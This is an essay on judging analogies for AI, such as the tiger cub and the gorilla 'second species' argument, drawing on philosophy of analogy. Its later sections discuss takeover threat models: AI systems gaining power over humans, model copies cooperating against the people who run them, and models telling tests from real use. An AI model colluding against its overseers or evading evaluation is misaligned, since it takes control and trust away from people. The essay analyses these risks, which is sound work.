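# Analogies Between AI and Human Minds, Animals and Groups, and How to Judge Them

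## What an analogy claims and how AI is compared with other things

People often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with something better known, such as an animal, a child, a weapon, a company or the human mind. An analogy is a comparison that infers something about one thing from its likeness to another. Scientists, politicians and journalists use analogies to explain how AI systems work, to argue about whether advanced AI will be dangerous, and to decide which existing laws should cover it. These analogies often conflict, and a vivid one can persuade people even if it is unsound. Judging an analogy starts with working out what it claims.

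In April 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, told CBS News that the best way to understand AI "emotionally" is to think of someone who has a "really cute tiger cub" (*"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*). Unless you can be very sure that it won't want to kill you when it grows up, he said, "you should worry".

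An analogy's source is the familiar thing it draws on, and its target is the thing it reaches a conclusion about. Hinton's source is the tiger cub. His target is AI, specifically the AI that companies will build later, since the cub becomes dangerous only once it has grown. He says that both are appealing and fairly harmless now and will become much stronger. He concludes that people should worry unless they have good assurance about what either will want once it has grown.

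Laid out like this, the comparison turns out to be quite modest. Hinton doesn't claim that AI will want to kill anyone. He puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks it won't. (He also estimates a 10% to 20% risk that AI will eventually take control from humans, but no fact about tigers could yield that number.)

The tiger can also be used to make a different claim. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) describes how his pet rabbit accidentally bit his finger while trying to bite a towel. Had the rabbit been a tiger, he writes, he would be dead. The rabbit meant no harm, so Smith's comparison is about strength, whereas Hinton's sentence is about what the animal wants. Showing that AI systems have no hostile wants would therefore answer Hinton's point but not Smith's.

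### Analogy, metaphor and anthropomorphism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out the form of an argument from analogy. The source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion doesn't follow with certainty, and the support for it varies enormously from case to case. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because equations of the same form govern both, and within the limits of the idealization this is close to proof. By contrast, an argument the philosopher Thomas Reid made in 1785 gives its conclusion very little support. He argued that other planets may have inhabitants because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and several have moons.

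Calling an analogy's conclusion "plausible" can mean that the likeness makes the conclusion more probable, or only that the conclusion deserves a proper investigation. Charles Darwin claimed only that comparing natural selection with the breeding of domestic animals made the idea probable "in some very slight degree", enough to justify testing it against a large number of facts. Hinton's tiger cub comparison is best read in the same way, as a reason to investigate the risk of disaster. It doesn't show that disaster is likely.

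A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another and leaves the comparison unstated. The metaphor "stochastic parrot", a well-known label for AI systems that produce text, becomes an analogy once someone concludes that these systems, like parrots, produce words without understanding them. Metaphors are easy to miss in technical vocabulary. *Metaphors for AI*, a research overview, describes a 2022 paper in which Murray-Rust, Nicenboim and Lockton warn designers that "learning" suggests a system generalizes as a person does, and that "bias" suggests an unbiased model is possible.

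Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, motives or feelings to something that is not human. *Seeing our reflection in the AI mirror*, from the Swiss technical university EPFL, gives typing "thanks" to the chatbot ChatGPT as an everyday example. *Anthropomorphism in AI* (Placani, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for attributing human-like traits to systems that lack them, which makes it an error by definition. The wider meaning is more useful for judging comparisons, because whether a system has a given human-like trait is often in dispute. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, deliberately uses human terms for Claude. The company expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default because it learned from so much human writing, and it thinks some human-like qualities may be desirable. The expectation could be wrong, but it rests on a stated cause that researchers can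 examine.

### Explaining, picturing and counting cases

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett distinguished three uses of analogy: explaining a new concept, evoking a picture, and adding a case to a reference class. A reference class is a set of past cases that someone thinks resemble the one they want to predict.

Explanation is the least troublesome use of analogy. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, notes that people often reason about electric current by thinking of flowing water. Similarly, calling a language model a "blurry JPEG of the web" conveys that a model may keep the general shape of its training text and lose the detail. Such a comparison succeeds if it helps the listener understand the idea.

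An analogy used as a picture conveys how the speaker sees a situation. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column from August 2026, compares superintelligence to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*, in which one family rules through a near-monopoly on dragons until it splits and both sides have them. Readers see at once that the worry is about who will hold powerful AI. They can't check any facts about dragons, but they don't need to unless someone offers the dragons as evidence.

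Supplying a case takes far more work. To use the tiger cub this way, someone would have to collect the records of big cats that people raised by hand, including those in which nothing happened, and count how many of the animals attacked their keepers. This would give a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class. The hard part would be arguing that AI belongs in a class with hand-raised cats. Barnett regards arguments of this type as weak until someone has made such a search without favoring the cases that suit their argument, and he accuses people in AI debates of often favoring such cases.

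Someone who says "AI companies are raising a tiger cub, so we should expect it to turn on us" is drawing a conclusion about AI from knowledge about tigers, without reporting any observation of an AI system. The claim still feels well supported because readers know that tiger cubs grow up to be dangerous. Gentner's account of analogy helps explain why. Once people have matched up two situations, they tend to fill gaps in their understanding of the less familiar one with features of the familiar one. She calls these additions candidate inferences, and people still have to check them against what they know about the less familiar situation.

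An analogy can also lose its qualifications when it is repeated. Hinton offered a tiger cub as a way to understand AI emotionally. Nolan (2025) reported the remark under the headline *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, which leaves out "emotionally", so it looks like a claim about what AI resembles.

### The range of comparisons

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 Institute for Law & AI review. He sorted them into five categories by the aspect of AI they describe, and noted what each tends to bring to policymakers' attention.

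| Category | An example | What the example emphasizes |
|---|---|---|
| Essence: what AI is | Black box | Opacity, and a lack of accountability |
| Operation: how AI works | Evolutionary process | Unpredictable results and "perverse" solutions |
| Relation: how people stand toward AI | Animal | Some autonomy without full human competence; who is liable for harm |
| Function: how people use AI | Electricity | Use across all industries, with effects on inequality |
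| Impact: side effects of AI | Pollutant | Damage to the reliability of online information |

Other entries include demons, slaves, judges, steroids and "mind children". Analogies in the same category can have opposite implications. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* contrasts "black box", which implies that nobody can work out how a system functions, with "organism", which implies that researchers can discover how it develops and works. International lawyers have likened autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals in combat, and Maas points out that these analogies lead to very different conclusions about whether such weapons are lawful.

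Maas uses "analogy" broadly, more or less interchangeably with "metaphor", and some of his entries, such as "software" or "generator of legal uncertainty", are closer to plain descriptions than to comparisons. He also holds that an analogy can't be wrong in itself, only more tenuous or less suited to a purpose. This seems right for analogies that only help us picture AI, but it is too lenient for those offered as arguments, because an argument's premises about tigers or AI can be false.

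*Metaphors for AI* describes a later scale by Oster, McCaleb and Mishra that runs from tool to organism to human to mythical being, with each step attributing more agency to AI. The overview also covers a study by Cheng and colleagues, who collected over 12,000 metaphors from a nationally representative sample of Americans over 12 months. During that time, the metaphors became warmer and more human-like but implied less competence. So people may be humanizing AI more for reasons other than being impressed by it.

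### How developers train a language model and turn it into an agent

A large language model is a neural network, a program in which layers of simple connected units turn an input text into a prediction. The units are called "neurons" because brains loosely inspired the design. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which is set through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. The first, pre-training, uses an immense quantity of material from across the internet. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text, and an algorithm compares these with the piece that actually comes next and shifts the weights slightly to make that piece more probable. Repeating this many times, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, produces a base model that can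 continue almost any kind of text. The second stage, post-training, shapes how the model responds. Developers train it further on selected examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more common. The scores may reflect which answers people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, whether an answer passes an automatic check. A high score is usually called a "reward", but it is a number in a calculation, and the model doesn't receive anything the way a dog receives a biscuit.

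An AI agent is a model that runs repeatedly with tools to carry out a task in many steps. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model produces a next step, such as a web search or a computer command. The surrounding software, known as scaffolding, executes that step, adds the result to the model's working text, and runs the model again. This loop continues until the task is done or something stops it. The weights normally stay fixed throughout, so whatever the agent learns during a task is kept only in its working text or stored notes. Developers can also run many agents together, often copies of one model, and have them exchange messages. Different analogies describe different parts of these systems. People compare the long adjustment of weights to evolution or to the learning a person does in one lifetime, post-training to a child's upbringing, and a set of interacting agents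 to a pack, a firm or a gang.

### Why people reach for comparisons

Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet, so nobody can observe one. In September 2026 President Trump proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that frontier AI, the most advanced current kind, be called "super intelligence". *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) objects that such terms distort people's understanding of the technology and misdirect their concern. Renaming today's systems would not let anyone observe superintelligence in the older sense.

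In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if no one deliberately slows things down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human team without AI. Because no such system exists yet, anyone who wants to know how one would behave has to reason from something other than the system itself.

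Archaeologists have the same trouble, because they can't watch the Moche potters of ancient Peru at work. They interpret odd marks on the necks of Moche pots by analogy with present-day Peruvian potters, who use similar marks to tell their pots apart when several potters share a kiln. Analogy may be the only way to explain the marks, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scholars dispute this.

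People can test analogies about AI systems that already exist, as researchers once tested an analogy between two drugs. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing compounds against spasms and saw that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed by analogy that meperidine might also kill pain. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans showed that it did. Schaumann used the analogy to decide what to look for, and nobody needed it after the tests. In the same way, someone who suspects that a current model will deceive people as a con man does can put the model in a situation where it would gain from deception and see whether it deceives.

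According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, performance on such tests before release does not reliably predict risk afterward, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did. For risks that may come with future capabilities, the report relies on modeling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. A laboratory study of a current model bears on superintelligence only if the two are alike in the respects that matter, so this too is reasoning by analogy, with today's model as the source. Today's model is a much closer source than a tiger, but nobody has yet been able to check how much of the likeness would remain after a large increase in ability.

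## Deciding which similarities matter

A source can resemble its target in most respects and still mislead people about it. For example, the drug warfarin reduces blood clotting, so doctors prescribe it to patients at risk of dangerous clots, and pest controllers use higher doses to kill rats. Suppose a researcher knows what warfarin does to ordinary rats and uses that to predict its effects on a human and on a wild rat from a farm where people have laid the poison for years. Warfarin also reduces clotting in humans, but the farm rat may well survive it, even though it shares almost everything with an ordinary rat.

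The reason lies in VKOR, an enzyme (a protein that drives a chemical reaction). The body needs vitamin K to make working clotting proteins, and each use converts the vitamin into a spent form, which VKOR restores. Warfarin blocks VKOR, so the usable form runs short, the clotting proteins come out defective, and the blood clots less. A susceptible rat that eats the bait dies of internal bleeding, as *Analysis of vkorc1 polymorphisms in Norway rats* describes. *Confirmation of warfarin resistance of naturally occurring VKORC1 variants* gives the same account of how the drug works in medicine.

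Some rats carry a mutation in the gene for part of VKOR that makes them resistant to warfarin. *Novel mutations in the VKORC1 gene of wild rats and mice* reports sequencing this gene in more than 250 animals from areas on four continents where people had used such poisons. The researchers found 23 mutations that alter the protein, 18 of them new. Their laboratory test could not confirm that every altered protein resists warfarin, and they did not know how the mutations protect a living animal. Doctors have found resistance in human patients too. For predicting what warfarin will do, a resistant patient may be more similar to a resistant rat than to a patient without resistance.

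An analogy's mechanism is the set of causes that give the source the trait in question. Here, warfarin acts on VKOR, which affects vitamin K and, in turn, clotting. We can learn about humans from an ordinary rat because the same mechanism operates in both.

### Why counting likenesses fails

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the rule that support for an analogy's conclusion rises with the number of similarities and falls with the number of differences. The rule can be drawn from John Stuart Mill's view that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion, unless we know it to be irrelevant. The encyclopedia's counterexample, from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, compares "has the same color as", said of swans, with "is congruent with", said of line segments. The two relations have the same logical properties, since everything matches itself, matching works in both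 directions, and two things that match a third match each other. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, so the rule would give some support to the conclusion that congruent line segments do too, though nobody would infer this.

Similarities also have no natural unit for counting. "Rats and humans are both mammals" could count as one similarity, or as dozens if someone lists hair, warm blood, milk and so on separately.

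General similarity can still be evidence of a shared mechanism. Related animals often inherit the same enzymes, so knowing that an animal is a mammal gives a researcher some reason to expect warfarin to work on it. An AI system isn't related to a wolf, so anyone comparing the two needs some other reason to think they share a mechanism.

### Hesse's table

In her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*, the philosopher Mary Hesse divided an analogy into three parts. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) illustrates them with her example of someone wondering whether there are humans on the moon. The Earth and the moon are both spherical, which is a known similarity, or "positive analogy". Only the Earth has an atmosphere, which is a known difference, or "negative analogy". The "neutral analogy" consists of features we know the Earth has but don't yet know whether the moon has,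 including human inhabitants.

The same layout works for a researcher who has seen warfarin act in rats and has not yet tried it in people.

| Rats | Humans | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Clotting proteins need vitamin K | Clotting proteins need vitamin K | Known likeness |
| VKOR restores spent vitamin K | VKOR restores spent vitamin K | Known likeness |
| Small, with a tail | Large, without a tail | Known difference |
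| Warfarin blocks VKOR | ? | Open question |
| Warfarin reduces clotting | ? | The conclusion at issue |

Each row compares the two species, and Hesse called these relations horizontal. Each column lists facts about one species, and she called the ways those facts bear on each other vertical relations. In the rat column, the facts about vitamin K and VKOR explain why warfarin reduces clotting, but the tail does not. So the lack of a tail in humans is no reason to doubt that warfarin reduces clotting in them too, while a human VKOR that warfarin could not block would be a very good reason.

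Hesse set three requirements for an acceptable argument from analogy. The source and target must share some observable properties. The vertical relations must be causal in some scientifically acceptable sense. And the known differences between source and target must not include any essential property or causal relation of the source.

Each of these requirements is sometimes too strict. Requiring observable likeness would exclude analogies in mathematics, and requiring a causal connection would exclude Benjamin Franklin's successful analogy between lightning and electricity. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its color, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Points attract the electrical fluid, so he guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He asked only for a test, writing "Let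 the experiment be made." He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and attraction to points, but they occurred together reliably enough in the laboratory to justify the test.

The last requirement is hard to apply because it depends on which differences are "essential". Physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid. Hesse held that this analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow. But whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion. A rat's small size doesn't affect whether warfarin reduces clotting, but it matters a great deal when choosing a dose.

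### Gentner on relations and surface features

The psychologist Dedre Gentner approached analogy from the other side, by asking how people interpret one. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, distinguishes attributes, which describe a single thing, from relations, which connect two or more. People who hear that a hydrogen atom is like the solar system do not conclude that the nucleus is yellow. They conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus as a planet revolves around the sun. (This was Ernest Rutherford's early picture of the atom.)

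People also favor some relations over others. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Gentner attributes this to systematicity, her term for a preference for relations that belong to a connected system. In both the solar system and the atom, an attractive force acts between two bodies, and each body's acceleration is that force divided by its own mass. The lighter body therefore accelerates more and revolves around the heavier one. Temperature affects neither the force nor the accelerations, so it is not part of this system.

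On this account, a set of connected relations carries over from rats to humans. Warfarin blocks VKOR, which keeps the body from restoring vitamin K, and without enough vitamin K the clotting proteins don't work properly. A comparison based on shared attributes but no shared relations, such as saying that a sunflower looks like the sun, may be appealing but explains very little. Gentner calls this a "mere appearance" match.

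Experiments suggest that people focus on relations when they interpret analogies. In one set of studies, people wrote interpretations of comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb." Their interpretations consisted mostly of relations, although the same people had used more attributes when describing the objects separately. They also gave the highest ratings to the analogies whose interpretations contained the most relational information. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) likewise report that adults judge an analogy sounder when the two sides share a connected system of relations.

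Finding a good analogy is harder. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino, who asked people to argue for a course of action in a scenario that paralleled the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants recalled the film and used it, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. So a comparison may come to mind because of surface similarities, even if the person then interprets it by its relations.

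A well-connected analogy can still support a false conclusion. Gentner said in 1983 that whether to accept an analogy's inferences is a separate question from its structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further, arguing that the more systematic of two analogies can be the weaker argument. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which might suggest that Mars has, or once had, simple life. Present-day Mars is the more systematic match because it is freezing, like Antarctica, whereas ancient Mars was warmer. But cold makes life harder to sustain, so the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars. Recognizing that the extra similarity weakens the argument requires knowing how cold affects living things.

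### Bartha's two requirements

The philosopher Paul Bartha wrote that encyclopedia entry, so he is criticizing his rivals in it. His own account starts from the vertical relations. His first requirement, prior association, is a clear connection within the source between the known similarities and the trait someone wants to infer. His second, potential for generalization, is a reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

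Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, turns these into a test. The first step is to identify the source's critical features, the ones the connection depends on. At least one of them must be known to have a counterpart in the target, and none may be known to lack one. Features that nobody has checked for a counterpart don't count against the argument at this stage.

For warfarin, the critical features are that clotting depends on vitamin K, that VKOR restores the vitamin, and that warfarin blocks VKOR. A researcher who knows that the first two hold in humans but doesn't know whether the third does can still investigate. A rat whose VKOR is known to resist warfarin fails the test, even though it shares every other feature in the table with ordinary rats.

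The connection need not be causal. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, and by analogy the cube should have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. The connection in the source is a proof. If the sides are *x* and *y* and the perimeter is fixed, then *x* + *y* = *c* for some constant *c*. The area is *x*(*c* − *x*), which is largest when *x* = *c*/2, so the sides are equal. This proof uses a formula for area, a fixed perimeter and a rule from calculus for finding a maximum. The guess about cubes is reasonable before anyone proves it because boxes have counterparts to all of these, and merely counting similarities between rectangles and boxes would not have supported it.

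Passing Bartha's test shows only that a conclusion is worth investigating. The test is easy to pass, and it gets easier the less people know about the target, because they can't know of a disqualifying difference in something they have never observed. An analogy about superintelligence could pass largely for this reason. Bartha's full model then grades arguments, for instance by how strong the connection in the source is, but these grades also depend on knowing something about the target.

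### Norton's objection and Bartha's reply

John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any such template can separate good analogies from bad. Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* lists arguments that had the right form but failed. The dark depressions on the moon look like seas but contain no water. Sound waves and water waves travel through a medium, so physicists supposed that light waves needed one too, and they gave up that belief after Einstein. A causal connection was available in each case. Philosophers have responded to such failures by adding conditions to the template, but Norton objects that however many they add, someone still has to make part of the judgment by intuition.

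Norton argues that an inference by analogy depends on a particular fact that covers both source and target, which he calls the "fact of analogy". Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, then grow and join it. Because mountain peaks on Earth catch the sun before the plains do, he concluded that the moon has mountains. According to Norton, the argument rests on the fact that straight rays of sunlight make the shadows in both places. Given that fact, Galileo needed only geometry to calculate that the highest peaks rose about four miles. The Earth was only a convenient illustration, and a head turning in lantern light would have served as well.

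On Norton's view, we assess an analogy by investigating the fact behind it. Physicists did this when they compared an atomic nucleus with a drop of liquid. John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the likenesses and differences, then worked out what the comparison predicted and checked it against measurements, rather than weighing one list against the other. The comparison described the nucleus's excited energy states badly but gave a good estimate of when a nucleus becomes unstable and splits, a difference that a single verdict on whether a nucleus is "like" a drop would have hidden.

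Bartha agrees that there is no universal logic of analogy and says he never meant to supply one. His main reply is that Norton's fact is often what a researcher hopes to discover, so it can't be the starting point. In the nineteenth century, some physicists guessed that atoms give off light at particular frequencies for the same sort of reason that a tuning fork gives off a particular note, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. The idea eventually failed, but Bartha thinks it was a plausible one to test, and the physicists would get no credit for it under Norton's theory.

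In *Author's responses*, Norton (2020) accepts that consequence. He says that nothing warranted the inference because the supposed fact was false, and "that is just as it should be". He allows that guidelines like Bartha's could be useful in practice, and that scientists can reason well without being able to name the fact they rely on, but he claims that justification must ultimately rest on an actual fact.

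Bartha and Norton are mostly answering different questions here. Bartha asks whether an analogy is worth testing given what people know now, and Norton asks what justifies its conclusion. Someone judging a comparison with a future AI system has to begin with Bartha's question, since the facts that would settle Norton's may not be available for years. But Norton's point limits how confident anyone can be in the comparison until then, because even a neat argument can't make up for not knowing how the system works.

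Despite both philosophers' caution, some analogies may be strong evidence. In *A causal approach to analogy*, Pietsch distinguishes analogies that help scientists develop a theory from those that predict an outcome, such as tests of a medicine on animals. He argues that predictive analogies can be highly reliable, provided that the differences between source and target are causally irrelevant to the outcome, but this irrelevance is hard to show.

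### What the mechanism does to the probability

A short calculation shows how much can depend on the mechanism. Suppose a new drug reduces clotting in rats. Let M be the claim that the mechanism responsible also operates in humans, and let Q be the claim that the drug reduces clotting in humans. M is either true or false, so the probability of Q is

P(Q) = P(M) × P(Q|M) + P(not M) × P(Q|not M)

where P(Q|M) means the probability of Q if M is true. The numbers that follow are invented. Say that P(Q|M) is 0.8, because the human body might break the drug down before it can act, and that P(Q|not M) is 0.1, because the drug might reduce clotting in some other way.

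If the researcher is fairly sure that humans share the mechanism and puts P(M) at 0.9, then P(Q) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If P(M) is only 0.2, then P(Q) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. The result in rats and the visible similarities between rats and humans are the same in both cases.

With these numbers, each rise of 10 percentage points in P(M) adds 7 points to P(Q). A similarity that changes none of the three inputs, such as both species having two eyes, adds nothing to P(Q). A difference between the species can reduce P(Q) through more than one input. A mutation in the human enzyme would lower P(M). If the human liver destroyed the drug quickly, the mechanism could still be present, but P(Q|M) might fall to 0.3. P(Q) would then be only 0.28, even with P(M) at 0.9.

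The probability of the trait without the mechanism also matters. If P(Q|not M) were also 0.8, P(Q) would be 0.8 whatever anyone believed about the mechanism, and the researcher would have learned nothing about Q from the rats. A base rate from similar drugs might help estimate this number. For most comparisons with AI, nobody has good figures for any of the three inputs, so a precise answer would be misleading. The formula is still useful because two people who disagree about Q can find out which input they disagree about.

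### The checks in order

1. **State the conclusion.** "Rats are like humans" can't be tested, whereas "warfarin will reduce clotting in humans" can. The conclusion has to come first because it determines which differences are relevant.

2. **Name the mechanism.** Say what gives the source the trait. For warfarin it is the blocking of VKOR. Someone who compares humanity's future with that of gorillas would have to say what it was about humans that left gorillas dependent on them. If no mechanism is known, a reliable correlation like Franklin's can justify a test, but it is a weaker basis for a prediction.

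3. **Look for the mechanism in the target.** This takes evidence about the target itself, and more facts about the source can't replace it. Finding that humans have VKOR is a start, and finding that warfarin blocks it is much better. If nobody has looked, the mechanism is an open question, and its absence from the list of known differences is no evidence that it is there.

4. **List the relevant differences.** A relevant difference is one that affects whether the conclusion carries over. It may remove part of the mechanism, as a mutation in VKOR does, or it may counteract the mechanism, as a liver that quickly destroys the drug would. Tails and whiskers can stay off the list. So can any difference that would leave the conclusion just as likely if it vanished.

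5. **State the limit.** The limit of an analogy is the point beyond which the source no longer tells us about the target. Ordinary rats support the conclusion that warfarin reduces clotting in people whose VKOR it can block. They don't show what dose is safe for a person, or whether a particular patient is resistant, and a doctor has to learn both from humans.

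## Writing a comparison out as an argument: gorillas and ants

Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival depends mostly on what people do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this fact in a radio interview, KVPR's *Experts Petition To Keep Computers On Humanity's Side* (2015), to explain why superintelligence worried him. He said that humans have this power over gorillas because of human intelligence, so machines that exceed it "could be very powerful relative to us".

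The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, reasons in much the same way. Intelligence gives humans power over other species, and people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so people will face the problem of keeping power over things more powerful than themselves. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. Humans are more intelligent than gorillas.
2. This is why the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas.
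3. People will build AI systems that are more intelligent than humans.
4. Greater intelligence would give those systems the same kind of power over humans.
5. So the fate of humans would depend more on those systems than on humans.

People who make the comparison in conversation usually leave out the fourth line, which extends the conclusion from gorillas to AI.

The conclusion is about dependence and doesn't mention harm. Gorillas face extinction in the wild because of people, but people are also trying to save them. To conclude that there would be a catastrophe, the argument needs premises about the AI systems' goals. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), which calls this the "second species" argument, adds the premises that the systems will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals and that those goals will conflict with ours. Both are easy to overlook in the gorilla comparison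 because the more powerful species is humans, who obviously have goals of their own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shortens the argument to one premise, that advanced AI would be like a second and more powerful species on Earth, and the conclusion "That's scary." He likes it as an appeal to intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

### What "intelligence" means in each premise

The argument works only if "intelligence" means the same thing throughout. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, a September 2026 essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, criticizes podcast guests for rarely defining the word before explaining what will happen when something has vastly more of it. The essay asks which properties of the animal the speaker is attributing to the software, and how anyone established them. Answering that the software will be "much smarter" doesn't help, because that relies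 on the same undefined word.

At least four meanings are in use, and the premises do better or worse depending on which one we choose.

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Does it explain human power over gorillas? | Will AI exceed humans in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tests | Poorly, since people had this power before they had tests | On many tests it already does |
| Speed of learning new things | Partly | Disputed, and scores on familiar tasks don't settle it |
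| Skill at reaching goals | Yes, almost by definition | Depends on the goals and on who resists |
| What a society can do with its stored knowledge and tools | Yes, very well | Only if AI systems form something like a society, or can use ours |

The AI researcher François Chollet defends the second meaning. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", because a system with enough training can do well at a task without being able to handle an unfamiliar one. Ngo similarly distinguishes systems that developers optimized for each task from systems that understand new tasks with little or no specific training.

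Test scores may show that AI will soon be more intelligent than humans, and the achievements of civilization may show how human intelligence affected gorillas. Even if both claims are right, they don't together support a conclusion about how AI will affect humans, because the first uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to do well on tests and the second uses it to mean the ability to build a civilization.

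Russell avoids this mistake by defining his terms. He calls a machine intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to further its objectives, and he defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. With these definitions, the step from intelligence to power is short. The hard part is then defending the premise that people will build such a machine. A machine that would reach its objectives despite many people trying to stop it already has most of the power that the argument was supposed to derive, and high test scores can't show that a machine has that power.

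Russell also rejects the idea of a single scale. A search engine remembers very well but can't plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program, so he expects no single moment at which AI "exceeds human intelligence". In Ngo's formulation, which doesn't require such a moment, AI systems will become better than people at the kinds of tasks by which people maintain and exert control. This seems to be the best version of the third premise because it specifies which abilities matter.

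### Whether human power comes from individual intelligence

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asks readers to compare a Stone Age genius, Alice, with Bob, who is of average intelligence but lives in the modern United States. Fetching water could take Alice a whole day of hard work, whereas Bob can have drinks, furniture and electronics delivered from other continents. Most of what Bob has came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than his own. He also benefits from coordination on a scale Alice never saw, through things such as banks and instant messaging.

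In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) makes the same case about chimpanzees. He lists three main mental differences between them and us: humans can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from each other, and cooperate closely within their groups. Early humans presumably had roughly our potential to learn science and mathematics, but they had no surrounding culture to teach them. Most of the gap in power opened later, while culture changed a great deal and brains changed little. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as history offers, and it is strong evidence against explaining human power by individual intelligence alone.

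Brains still matter. Gorillas in zoos spend their whole lives around human culture without learning physics. The most likely mechanism combines a brain that can learn from others with many generations to learn from.

If so, a machine smarter than any single person need not be more powerful than humanity. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, worked on it. We shouldn't expect a system somewhat smarter than one person to outdo a hundred thousand people. She makes an exception for work limited by the ability of the best individual. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve a 10, the first AI to solve a 10 surpasses all of human society at that work while being only slightly better than the best mathematician.

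One reply is that AI systems can form a collective too. A human physicist spends years learning what other physicists know, whereas a developer can copy a trained model in full and run many copies together. Ngo expects replication, cultural learning among AI systems and repeated self-improvement to be important in the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. AI systems also learn from text that people have accumulated over centuries, so they don't start from scratch. Grace largely accepts this. Her best guess is that AI systems will be better than humans at using that knowledge and at coordinating, which would make them more competitive than a comparison of individuals suggests.

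The gorilla comparison survives the argument that human power is collective, but it now has to ask whether AI systems together could outdo a human society whose members have AI tools of their own. The ability to copy a model doesn't settle this, because some knowledge is built into factories and habits that nobody has written down, and a thousand copies may all make the same mistake. It also matters whether the copies would cooperate with one another against the people who run them, and we can't learn that by studying human culture.

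### Whether the gap would be as large

Vinding also objects that humans have already taken the "zero-to-one" steps from no symbolic language to language and from no cumulative technology to some. A superintelligence could improve our physics, but it couldn't repeat the step from having no physics to having some. He concludes that our relation to AI won't be like chimpanzees' relation to us.

He also doubts that humans are clustered near the bottom of a long scale of ability. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. Vinding puts a beginner at about 300 and the highest-rated human, Magnus Carlsen, at 2882, while perfect play might rate about 3600. On these figures, the gap between beginner and champion is more than three times the gap between champion and perfect play.

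In a contest, though, the smaller distance may be enough. The Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where *d* is the difference in ratings. With *d* = 718 this comes to 0.016, so Carlsen would get about 1.6 points from 100 games. A lead that looks modest on Vinding's scale would still mean losing almost every game. Speed could have a similar effect without any zero-to-one step, since a person who was awake for only one day a month would soon struggle to keep up with everyone else. These points don't restore the likeness to chimpanzees. They suggest that humans could lose control across a much smaller gap, provided that the contest depends mainly on skill.

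### Elephants, cats and emus

Most struggles for power depend on more than intelligence. Grace observes that elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage far short of domination. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty all help a person gain power. An AI system may start with none of these, and its owner receives the payment for any valuable work it does.

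Humans design AI systems and decide what they are allowed to own, whereas gorillas did neither for humans. Bostrom himself called it "our great advantage" that people make the first move by creating the AI. This is a large relevant difference, although it may shrink as people come to rely on the systems. When the interviewer asked why we couldn't pull the plug, Bostrom replied that it is no longer clear where the off switch to the internet is.

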